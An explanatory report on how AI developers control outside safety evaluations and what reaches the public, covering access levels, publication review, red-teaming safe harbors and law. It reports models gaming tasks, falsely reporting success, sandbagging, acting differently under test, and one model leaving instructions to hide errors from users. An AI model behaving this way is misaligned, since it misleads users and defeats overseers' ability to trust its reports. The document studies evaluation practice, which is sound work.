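# How AI developers control which safety findings reach the public

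## Where can a developer control what is learned about its models?

The few companies that train the most capable AI models also hold most of the means of finding out what is wrong with them. A safety finding is a result about the harm a model could do, its tendency to behave badly, or how well its safeguards work. A developer, a company that trains and releases AI models, usually runs its models on its own servers, keeps the records of their training, employs many of the people who study them and negotiates the contracts that give outsiders internal access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, that the developer can do much to shape the timing, scope and outcome of any assessment that draws on non-public information.

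### Who produces findings, and where they appear

The developer's own staff test models during training and before release. They have more access to the models than anyone else, but they work for a company with a product to sell. Outside evaluators are people or organizations that the developer does not employ, though some work for it under contract. The best known are METR and Apollo Research, which study whether models could escape human control. SecureBio works on biological risks and Irregular on cyberattacks. OpenAI states in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all such evaluators, that some decline, and that no payment depends on the result.

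The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, test some models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit both with finding problems that developers then fixed. In the same paper, they estimate that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes together probably employ only a few hundred people.

Other researchers work without the developer's invitation. Academics mostly test the product that any customer can buy. Journalists work from documents and interviews, and often examine the testing arrangements rather than the models. For example, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) compared OpenAI's announcement of new outside assessments with the terms that the evaluators had published.

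Results from contracted evaluators most often reach the public through a system card, the report on a model's tests and safeguards that a developer publishes when it releases the model. Some evaluators also publish their own reports, which are usually longer than the summary in the system card. Academics and developers' research teams write papers, and government institutes issue assessments.

### Forms of access

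Suppose a model hides its mistakes from users. When a user asks it to repair a program, it fails, notes the failure in its reasoning text, and reports success in its answer. How much a tester could learn about this habit depends on what the developer lets the tester see and do.

| Form of access | What the tester gets | What it could add about the hidden mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and reads outputs, nothing more | Exposes false reports of success, if the tester can check the work |
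| Raw chain of thought | The model's reasoning text, before the developer hides or summarises it | Separates concealment from plain error |
| Version without safety refusals ("helpful-only") | A model that answers any request, harmful ones included | Shows whether the habit extends to tasks that the public version refuses |
| Fine-tuning | Further training on the tester's own examples | Shows how easily training strengthens or removes the habit |
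| Checkpoints | Saved versions from different points in training | Dates the start of the habit |
| Weights and activations | The learned numbers that make up the model, and the values it computes on a given input | Allows a search for internal signs of a recognised error, even where the reasoning text has none |
| Internal records | Training data, logs, documents, conversations with staff | Shows whether training rewarded the habit and whether staff already knew of it |

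Every row below the first describes deeper access. Researchers also use the terms black-, grey- and white-box access, but they define them differently. Brundage and colleagues class access to the chain of thought as grey-box. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, say it can come with black-box access. They also count fine-tuning as white-box, whereas Brundage and colleagues put it in a separate "outside-the-box" class, along with internal records. A reader therefore learns little from a claim of "grey-box access" without a list of what the evaluator received.

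METR's (2026) report on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol lists what OpenAI supplied: the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), the raw chain of thought, a setup guide and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. In November 2026 OpenAI promised four evaluators more, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with its researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

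Charnock and colleagues found that the time evaluators get with a model before release also varies, from none to more than 20 working days.

The same paper sets out developers' reasons for caution. A tester who can fine-tune a model and study its safety filters learns how to get around them, and a leak would pass that knowledge to attackers. Even the probabilities that a model assigns to its next word can reveal its size and design to a competitor. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Supervising this work takes staff time, often just before a launch. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms, though they concede that some technical tools are not yet efficient enough for large-scale use.

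### Six points of control

The hidden mistakes could go undiscovered or unreported because of what happens at any of six stages: choosing the question, getting access, running the test, interpreting the results, approving the text and publishing it. This can happen without anyone forbidding the finding.

Managers at the developer choose the questions for their own staff and negotiate them with contracted evaluators. OpenAI describes some of this outside work as open-ended testing, in which evaluators apply their own methods. In narrower jobs, evaluators review OpenAI's methods, or subject experts try the model and fill in a survey. An evaluator whose contract covers biological weapons has no reason to check whether the model admits to a failed calculation. Sometimes the evaluator narrows the question. METR concentrated on what GPT-5.6 Sol could do, rather than how it tended to behave, because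 it considered capability the more important limit on catastrophic risk from current models. Its remarks about the model concealing misbehaviour came from observations made along the way and from incidents OpenAI had shared. Questions that nobody asks leave no record, and Delborne (2016), in *Suppression and dissent in science*, thinks suppression when questions are chosen is perhaps the hardest kind to measure.

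As long as a developer keeps a model on its own servers, it alone decides what access to give. By default, OpenAI gives evaluators models that it intends for the public or considers ready for production. It gives deeper access where an evaluation needs it, which leaves OpenAI to judge when that is. A finding can be lost at this stage even if the developer never refuses a request, because researchers plan around the access they expect to get. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, interviewed AI researchers and found that some had dropped whole lines of work for lack of a suitable model. An evaluator who goes ahead without access to the chain of thought would see only that the model sometimes wrongly reports success, which looks like ordinary error.

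The evaluator then runs the test, but on the developer's machines and within the developer's limits. Brundage and colleagues list several problems: very low caps on the number of requests, faults that appear only after hours of testing, mid-test model updates that invalidate earlier results, and weaker versions that providers substitute without notice when their servers are busy. If the model hid its mistakes in one long task out of two hundred, an evaluator with five days and a low cap might never see it happen. Developers also often decline to guarantee that they will not train on the evaluator's test material. A later model could then do well on those tasks because it had learned them, but still hide its mistakes elsewhere.

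The evaluator interprets the results in its own report, and the developer interprets them in the system card. The choice of interpretation can matter more than the data. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. When METR counted the cheating as failure, the estimate was about 11.3 hours. When it excluded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, and when it counted them as successes, more than 270. METR called none of the figures robust. The hidden mistakes can also be interpreted in more than one way, since a model that falsely reports success may be concealing a mistake or may not have noticed it. Bucknall and Trager found that researchers who know little about a model's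 design and training often cannot say why it behaves as it does. A careful evaluator who lacks that knowledge would probably choose the milder interpretation.

The fifth point is approval before publication. A developer's employees go through publication review, in which the company can approve, change, delay or stop a text. Contracted evaluators often face a similar review. OpenAI has published contract excerpts that require an evaluator to submit its text for written approval and that treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI says the review is meant to protect confidential information and check facts. Even a reviewer who keeps strictly to that purpose could remove a transcript that shows a model hiding its mistake, leaving the evaluator with no evidence for its claim. The evaluator may also soften the claim before anyone reviews it, because access to the next model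 depends on good relations with the developer. Brundage and colleagues see this as an implicit pressure to avoid findings that could endanger that access.

The developer also controls publication, deciding what goes into the system card and when the card appears. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI said it reports outside testers' findings in system cards "where possible and relevant". According to Brundage and colleagues, system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little about their methods, and Google DeepMind usually does not name them. A developer could reduce a page of evidence about hidden mistakes to a line about occasional inaccurate status reports. An evaluator with permission to publish can supply the missing detail, as METR, Apollo and Irregular have done for OpenAI models.

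### Closed and open-weight models

Most of this control comes from keeping the model's weights private, so that everyone else uses the model through the developer's service. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A tester with enough computing power can then run the model privately, read its full reasoning text, inspect its activations, fine-tune it and publish the results without asking anyone.

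In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR lists its past evaluations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships, and its evaluation of the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen as having "no company involvement". Outside evaluations of open-weight models can also appear soon after release. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 8 July, with mixed results on safeguards and security.

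A developer can release a model's weights without releasing the other items in the table, such as training data, earlier checkpoints or internal records. A tester could therefore establish that an open-weight model hides its mistakes and still not know whether training rewarded that behaviour. Outsiders usually get the weights only on release day, too late to affect the decision to release. There are also some tests that most outsiders cannot run. To estimate the worst case before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible. It asked outside evaluators to review that work rather than repeat it, because few organisations outside the large developers have the equipment.

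Openness has its own drawback, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024, *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*). If a tester then finds a dangerous ability, the developer can correct the next model but not the copies people already have.

### Suppression, control and intent

Sociologists of science use the term "direct suppression" for open action against an unwelcome finding or its author, such as a ban on publication or a dismissal. Martin (2012), in *Suppression of Dissent*, adds that a powerful group takes this action because it sees the statement or the work as a threat.

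Indirect suppression prevents or discourages unwelcome findings through access, funding, contracts or fear, without anyone openly forbidding them. Martin attributes it to powerful groups' hold over major institutions, especially in employment and education.

A developer can control a finding without intending to hide it. A request cap may protect an overloaded server, and a confidentiality rule may protect a trade secret, even if each also keeps a finding from the public. From here on, "control" means the power to decide, and any claim about motive needs separate evidence.

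A developer can have the power to withhold a finding and still publish it, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol. During training, the model began leaving instructions for later versions of itself, advising them to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. OpenAI controlled the model, the records and the evaluators' access. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI published the finding itself. METR wrote that OpenAI's review of METR's report on the same model changed none of the report's conclusions. It also told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

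## What can researchers study without a developer's invitation?

Anyone with an account can test a released model and publish the results without showing the developer a draft. But to open an account, a researcher has to accept the developer's terms of service, which include a usage policy listing what customers may not ask the model to do. If the researcher breaks that policy, the developer can close the account or sue for breach of contract.

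Some tests clearly comply with the policy. For example, a researcher who suspects that a model hides its mistakes can give it broken programs to repair and compare its reports with the results. But to find out whether the model will explain how to make a nerve agent when someone disguises the request as a chemistry exercise, the researcher has to send such requests, probably hundreds with small variations, and count how many the model answers. Someone who wanted to make the nerve agent would do much the same. The developer sees the requests and the account details but not the purpose, so monitoring that catches that person will often catch the researcher too.

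### Company rules in 2024

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) described how these rules affected "red teaming", or deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. Uninvited testers had already found serious flaws. Some showed that safeguards failed when users wrote in less common languages. Others removed a model's safeguards through its developer's paid fine-tuning service without the developer noticing. Yet most large companies' terms prohibited much of this work.

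The paper compares the policies of seven companies as of early 2024, including whether each offered a safe harbor. A safe harbor is a promise not to sue or suspend people who test a system in good faith under stated rules.

| Developer and model | Researcher access programme | Safe harbor | Discloses how it enforces its policy | Gives reasons for enforcement | Allows appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
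| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Google, Gemini | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection, Inflection-1 | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Meta, Llama 2 | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Midjourney, v6 | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Cohere, Command | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |

No company earned full marks for its safe harbor. Most existing safe harbors covered only traditional security faults, such as a way into another customer's account. They did not cover flaws such as a model producing hate speech when a researcher prompted it to. Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

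According to Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. To protect researchers' anonymity, they described only the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper. Southen had reported that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning, explanation or refund, at a cost of hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses to stop banned users from signing up again. Its terms warned anyone whose deliberate copyright infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

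This is weak evidence of how often companies suspended researchers. The paper doesn't count suspensions, its authors were campaigning to change the rules, and they say OpenAI was often lax about enforcement. But they also relied on conversations with people who did this kind of research, so they missed anyone the rules had already deterred.

A researcher may need the same account for years of other work, so the threat of losing it can influence what they test. Longpre and colleagues report that many researchers waited for someone else to try a method first. Some might test milder attacks, or use text instead of more shocking images. Others showed their findings only to close contacts because they did not know what they could safely publish.

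A researcher could instead apply to an official access programme, which might offer free credits or deeper access. Companies often did not tell applicants they had been rejected. The authors also had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped, though they had no figures on who got in.

On 5 March 2024, several of the authors announced an open letter on the website of the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University. The letter asked companies to promise a legal safe harbor, which would protect researchers from lawsuits if they followed established rules for reporting flaws, and a technical safe harbor, which would protect their accounts. Both would cover research on every kind of harmful output that the companies' usage policies prohibited, and a company would no longer be the sole judge of whether researchers had acted in good faith.

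An attacker can claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged this risk and suggested that universities or nonprofits vet researchers in advance, or that an independent body review appeals after a suspension. They argued that the legal promise would not protect attackers, because anyone who relied on it would have to show afterwards that they had followed the rules.

After reading an early draft of the paper, and before the letter appeared, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The authors welcomed this but thought it was still unclear which activities the policy protected. Cohere allowed stress tests and adversarial attacks on its service but did not explicitly promise not to sue.

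### Hacking law and copyright law

A company can change its terms at any time, so the 2024 ratings may be out of date. US law has changed less. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, lets prosecutors bring charges and companies sue over unauthorised access to a computer. In 2022 the Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. HackerOne (2025), a company that organises security testing for other firms, complained that this policy still did not expressly cover tests of AI for harms outside security, such as bias. HackerOne has a commercial interest in such testing, but the gap also affects unpaid researchers. Even a wider policy would restrain only prosecutors, so a developer could still sue. OpenAI has already alleged in court that The New York Times hacked its model while gathering evidence for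 a copyright suit.

Copyright law may also restrict research done without a developer's invitation. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and the software behind an AI model may be such a work. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for an exemption for AI "trustworthiness" research so that they could test for bias, sexual content, copyright infringement and other harmful output.

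Opponents of the exemption included groups that license the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They feared that manufacturers would build AI into disc players and that the exemption would then let people break into the players. They also argued that the researchers' real obstacle was the companies' terms of use, which a copyright exemption could not change. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Department of Commerce, supported an exemption. According to the Federal Register (2024), the agency accepted academics' statements that section 1201 had a "chilling effect" on their work.

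The Register advised against the exemption and the Librarian refused it. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register largely agreed with the opponents about the cause. She found that companies' control of their closed platforms was holding up the research, so an exemption would not help. She also examined the methods that researchers had described:

- Someone who opens a new account after a ban still logs in with valid details. Most district courts do not treat this as circumvention.
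- A program that slows down its requests to stay under a usage limit is closer to obeying the limit than evading it.
- A jailbreak prompt, worded to make a model answer what it would normally refuse, does not appear to be circumvention either. The safeguards do not work like a lock that needs a key, since an almost endless variety of prompts gets past them in ordinary use.

Supporters of the exemption took some comfort from this reasoning, judging by the title of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office*. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that had backed the petition, had repeatedly asked the Office to confirm that such techniques were lawful under section 1201. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office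 stressing that the refusal did not judge the research itself.

This was only a partial win. The Register relied on a limited record, and a court could disagree with her. She also said that she was not endorsing researchers' violations of a platform's terms, and that hacking through a login system could still violate section 1201. The Librarian urged Congress to address the broader issue.

The next exemption review is under way, and the first comments are due on 7 December 2026, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. The Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists an exemption for good-faith security research but none for AI trustworthiness research. The security exemption does little to help researchers study a model on a developer's servers, because it requires them to work on a lawfully acquired device or have the operator's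 permission. Any new exemption is very unlikely to take effect before October 2027.

A researcher in late 2026 can cite the Copyright Office's view that jailbreak prompts are probably not circumvention. If the work counts as security research, the researcher can also cite the Justice Department's policy, but neither requires a developer to keep the researcher's account open.

### Limits that need no ban

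Even a researcher whose account is safe can study only what the service shows. The service often doesn't show the raw chain of thought, so someone testing the public version may be unable to tell a concealed mistake from an honest one.

Academic researchers complained to the Copyright Office that platforms could withdraw access they had once given, such as access to logits, the raw scores a model uses to choose its next word. They added that companies sometimes do not disclose which model a product uses.

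Refusals are also hard to interpret from outside. When a request fails, the model may have declined it, a separate filter may have blocked it, or the website may have cut off the answer. Longpre and colleagues point out that people testing a closed system often cannot tell which of these happened. Researchers who credit a model with refusing dangerous requests may have measured a filter instead, which the developer could remove or replace without changing the model.

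When a developer retires a model, outside researchers can no longer check results published about it. Suppose a team reports that a model hides one mistake in ten, and the developer then replaces it with a model that hides none. The developer may have fixed the fault, or the team may have measured the old model badly, but outside researchers can't retest that model to find out.

Developers have an ordinary reason to retire old models, which take up servers and staff time, but they can keep some available for a while. For example, OpenAI lets approved customers continue existing work on an older version of GPT-Rosalind, its model for biology and drug discovery, alongside the newer GPT-6 version.

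OpenAI chose not to open GPT-Rosalind to the public. It launched the model in April 2026 only for approved business customers in the United States, including the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that researchers were warning at the time that such models could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. OpenAI extended access to eligible organisations worldwide from 11 September, according to an update to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

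OpenAI's conditions for access to the initial preview suit a drug company better than a small group of critics. On the application page, *Request access*, OpenAI asked for research with a clear public benefit, strict security, procedures for reporting misconduct and a named person in charge of safety. The applicant also had to show government identification. OpenAI gave biomedical science, public health and defence against biological attack as examples of suitable research. A biosecurity group might qualify under the last, but OpenAI did not mention testing the model itself for faults.

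US university labs can apply through a separate academic plan. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, the plan does not include API access, which lets a researcher's own program send requests to the model. Without it, a test with thousands of prompts would be difficult. Approved customers are also not allowed to share their access with outside users, so an uninvited tester cannot use a customer's access instead.

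OpenAI reports that GPT-Rosalind beat the general-purpose model GPT-5.4 on six of eleven tasks in LABBench2, a biology research benchmark. It also reports that the model's best of ten attempts at predicting what an RNA sequence does ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts. The gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics supplied unpublished sequences for that test, a sensible precaution because the model could not have seen them in training. However, outsiders cannot repeat the test without both the sequences and access to the model. People without approval have to take both results largely on trust, and they cannot test for themselves how well the safeguards work.

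Anthropic made a similar choice with one of the two models it released in June 2026. It opened Claude Fable 5 to all users but limited Claude Mythos 5 to partners in Glasswing, a programme for selected organisations, as reported in The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). At that point, researchers outside Glasswing could test Fable 5 but not Mythos 5.

A few days later both models went offline, this time because of the US government. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using them, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic wrote in a statement, which the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, that the government's letter cited national security but gave no specific details of the concern. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the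 law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

The order applied to foreign nationals, but Anthropic switched the models off for every customer. McCann (2026) suggests in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* that the company had no reliable way to tell foreign nationals from other customers. He reports that the Department of Commerce issued the order and that the suspension lasted 19 days.

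For those 19 days, uninvited researchers could not test Fable 5, regardless of what Anthropic's terms allowed. The order also threatened research inside the company, since it covered foreign employees. When Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, it added new safeguards. Refusal rates measured before the order and in July may therefore describe different systems, though both are called Fable 5.

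### Do open-weight models fill the gap?

Researchers without a developer's invitation can study open-weight models, and many already do. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that most uninvited testing focused on OpenAI's models and Meta's Llama models. Llama was popular partly because nobody could suspend a researcher who ran it on their own computer.

Open-weight models are well suited to studying how language models work in general. A researcher could train one with rewards for reporting success and see whether it starts to hide its mistakes. They could then look for signs of this behavior in the model's internal activity and try to train it away. Another team could repeat the experiment years later on an identical copy, which makes open weights a better safeguard against a model's retirement than any developer's promise to keep it running.

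The experiment would show one way the habit can arise. Determining whether a particular closed model has the habit, and whether it arose there for the same reason, would require studying that model and its training records.

Researchers can't use open-weight models to answer questions about the service around a closed model, such as whether OpenAI's safeguards stop an approved GPT-Rosalind customer from getting dangerous help, or what changed in Fable 5 between June and July. Nor can they use them to study the conversations that millions of people have with a closed product. Longpre and colleagues contrast these products with social media, where outsiders can read the public posts. Chatbot conversations are private, and normally only the developer can study them in bulk.

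Researchers who use open weights can still be bound by the developer's terms. Under the Llama 2 licence, a user who relied on the model's outputs in an intellectual-property lawsuit would lose the right to use the model. Meta could not delete the user's copy, but it could argue that any further use was unlawful.

Sometimes a flaw in an open-weight model suggests that a closed model has the same flaw. A researcher might develop a jailbreak on a downloaded model, where no one monitors their prompts, and suspect that it also works on Fable 5. To check, they would need an Anthropic account and would have to send the kind of prompt that can get it suspended.

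## How does limited access change what invited evaluators find?

An invited evaluator can often do things an ordinary customer cannot, such as testing a model before release or with its safeguards switched off. But the developer still decides how much of the model the evaluator sees, how long the work lasts, which questions it covers and who may take part. These decisions can change what the evaluator finds before anyone drafts a report.

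On 1 December 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute published a test of three OpenAI models. The models had to take over the research systems of Zero Energy, a simulated company network the institute had built with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

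The institute ran these tests with the models' safeguards disabled. According to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI says it gave the institute a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and released the model with stricter protections. A tester with only the public version might have been refused and learned little about what the model could do.

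The result also depended on how long each run was allowed to last. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours, so if the institute had stopped every run after a day, it would have recorded at least half of those successes as failures.

Limited time can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A router fault in Zero Energy gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators with more time can repeat tests and correct such faults, which reduces false alarms as well as missed findings.

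### What each level of access can rule out

Well before these models existed, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that an auditor with only black-box access cannot examine a model thoroughly. A model accepts almost endless inputs, so an auditor who sends ten thousand prompts and sees nothing wrong has learned only about those prompts. The auditor could easily miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. An auditor who can see the model's internal values can calculate which inputs are likely to cause bad behaviour instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues thought developers could allow this without handing over the weights, by giving auditors an interface to the developers' own servers.

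Access has improved since then. By January 2026, Charnock and colleagues could cite evaluators who had received chains of thought and longer testing periods, though access still varied between evaluations. Their paper, which Casper co-wrote, proposes three access levels to define the "appropriate" access that signatories of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice promise outside evaluators.

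Charnock and colleagues describe what evaluators can do at each level. The last two columns of this table are inferences from those methods.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What a clean result can largely rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Inputs and outputs, chain of thought, checkpoints, a version without refusals, control over the safety filters, outline information about training and testing | Dangerous abilities that appear with ordinary prompting | Abilities that only further training brings out; hidden behaviours |
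| AL2 | All of AL1, plus fine-tuning, the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, the filters' responses, and details of the developer's own test methods | Abilities that modest fine-tuning would unlock; well-known ways past the filters | Backdoors, and deliberate underperformance that shows in neither answers nor reasoning |
| AL3 | All of AL2, plus activations, the freedom to set its own training objectives, full internal test reports and transcripts, and a detailed breakdown of the training data | Many hidden behaviours; serious mistakes in the developer's own tests | Whatever current methods cannot detect, and anything missing from the records |

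Charnock and colleagues count all of AL1 as black-box access. An evaluator who can switch off a model's filters and read its reasoning can tell whether it is unable to answer a dangerous question or is refusing to. Even so, Charnock and colleagues expect AL1 evaluators to find only obvious problems. They partly attribute this to a lack of time, which is odd because they give AL1 and AL2 the same minimum of 20 working days.

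At AL2, the evaluator can fine-tune the model. Safety training may suppress knowledge in a model without removing it, and a little further training on suitable examples can bring that knowledge out. Word probabilities help evaluators detect rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts. An evaluator who tries 500 times has about a 61% chance of never seeing it. With word probabilities, the evaluator can estimate how likely that answer was even when the model gave a different one.

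Charnock and colleagues think developers could already provide AL2, because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing safeguards could probably deal with any that remain. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have already provided parts of it by giving the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety filters, with details of how the filters worked and where they had failed.

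AL3 matters most if a model might be "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly in a test. A sandbagging model gives poor answers, as does a model that lacks the ability, but its activations may show that it could have answered correctly. Researchers have had some success using activations to detect sandbagging in open-weight models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried this on a closed model.

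None of these levels protects the evaluator from a developer that hides records or gives false answers. Brundage and colleagues use a separate four-level scale for how far an audit relies on the company's word. They say that auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the top level, and that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

### How much a clean result is worth

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 30% of new models have a certain dangerous behaviour. Evaluators with shallow access find it in 40% of the models that have it, and evaluators with deep access find it in 90%. Neither group ever reports the behaviour in a model that lacks it. If each group tests the same 1,000 models, the results look like this:

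| | Shallow test | Deep test |
|---|---|---|
| Models with the behaviour | 300 | 300 |
| Evaluators find it | 120 | 270 |
| Evaluators miss it | 180 | 30 |
| Models with a clean result | 880 | 730 |
| Share of clean results that are wrong | about 20% | about 4% |

Before testing, a model has a 30% chance of having the behaviour. If a shallow test doesn't find it, the chance is still 180 out of 880, or about 20%. If a deep test doesn't find it, the chance is 30 out of 730, or about 4%.

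In either case, the developer could truthfully write in its system card that outside evaluators found no evidence of the behaviour. A reader who mistook the shallow test for a deep one would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of five, even though nobody had altered the evaluators' findings.

Hiring a second evaluator does not necessarily help. If a second shallow test had an independent 40% chance of finding the behaviour, two clean results would lower the estimated risk to about 13%. But if both evaluators would miss the behaviour for the same reason, such as not being allowed to fine-tune the model, the estimate would stay at about 20%.

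Shallow access matters less when the behaviour is rare. If only 5% of models had it, a model that passed a shallow test would still have about a 3% chance of having it. This fits the advice of Charnock and colleagues, who think AL1 may be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model and would reserve AL3 for models much more capable than their predecessors.

Evaluators rarely know how often their tests miss a behaviour, because measuring this requires models already known to have the behaviour. A detailed account of the evaluators' access is often the best available clue to how often their tests miss it.

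### Time, and what evaluators could not check

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, for both its own staff and outside testers. OpenAI had allowed six months for GPT-4, and one person who tested that model told the newspaper that testers had found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it balanced speed with thoroughness.

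That reply is reasonable for tests that already exist, because a computer can run a thousand standard questions overnight. Automation helps less when an evaluator notices something strange and needs to design a new test for it. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack time to design new methods, adapt old ones or repeat tests that failed.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic gave outside evaluators little time before release. They had Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a week or less. The EU code treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues discuss time frames longer than 20 days, but they found no leading developer that appeared to have allowed one.

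Longer testing may delay a launch and make the results less relevant. A developer may still be changing the model during those 20 days, so the evaluator may test a version that differs from the one customers get.

Deeper access can partly make up for lack of time. An evaluator who can see word probabilities needs fewer attempts to get a reliable estimate. More documents do not help in the same way, because someone with five days may not have time to read them. Documents also cannot replace access to the model's internals, because a backdoor can be very hard to find from outside even with the whole training dataset.

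Some evaluators have acknowledged limits to their findings. Apollo Research saw low rates of deception in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but was concerned that the model might have behaved well because it recognised the tests. Test results are a weaker guide to everyday behaviour if the model can tell when it is being tested. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the developer's full test reports and transcripts could help evaluators work out whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test.

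In another case from 2025, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This was more informative than no statement, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it. If OpenAI's tests missed the same problem as METR's, the two sets of results would agree and both would be wrong.

The UK institute listed many limits to its Zero Energy results. The simulated network had no human defenders and no cloud services, so a real company might be harder to break into. But the models might have done better with improved tools, a larger budget or a human to guide them. The institute did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which may matter more to many organisations than what a model can do alone.

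Developers can also limit which members of an evaluator's team see confidential material. Brundage and colleagues recommend letting a few of the auditors read certain information on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement, as one way to protect trade secrets. But those few may be unable to ask their colleagues for help interpreting it. If only a lawyer is allowed to read the training records, for example, the team may miss a technical warning sign.

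### Who gets invited

By choosing its evaluators, a developer also chooses much of what they will look for. OpenAI gave different assignments to the four evaluators that it promised deeper access in November 2026, as ITPro reported:

- Apollo Research would examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR would assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.
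- Transluce would look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire would analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, though it would also publish what it found.

The four assignments address important questions, but none concerns biological weapons. OpenAI may cover that subject under other contracts. Still, a reader who sees four independent reports on OpenAI could easily assume they cover all the main risks.

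A developer can end up with less thorough evaluators without trying to. Suppose one evaluator asks for four weeks and permission to fine-tune the model, while another can finish in five days with AL1 access. A manager whose launch is ten days away will probably hire the second. In the invented example above, that could mean hiring an evaluator who misses 60% of dangerous models rather than 10%. The public would then get more clean results, even though the manager chose on speed.

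Brundage and colleagues also worry about companies "shopping for favorable auditors". To prevent this, they propose standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between auditing firms and AI companies. They also want alternatives to having the audited company pay for the audit. At present, developers usually negotiate a separate contract with each evaluator and rarely publish the terms. If a developer does not invite an evaluator back, outsiders usually cannot tell whether the reason was an unwelcome finding, a disagreement over money, or a change in the topics being tested.

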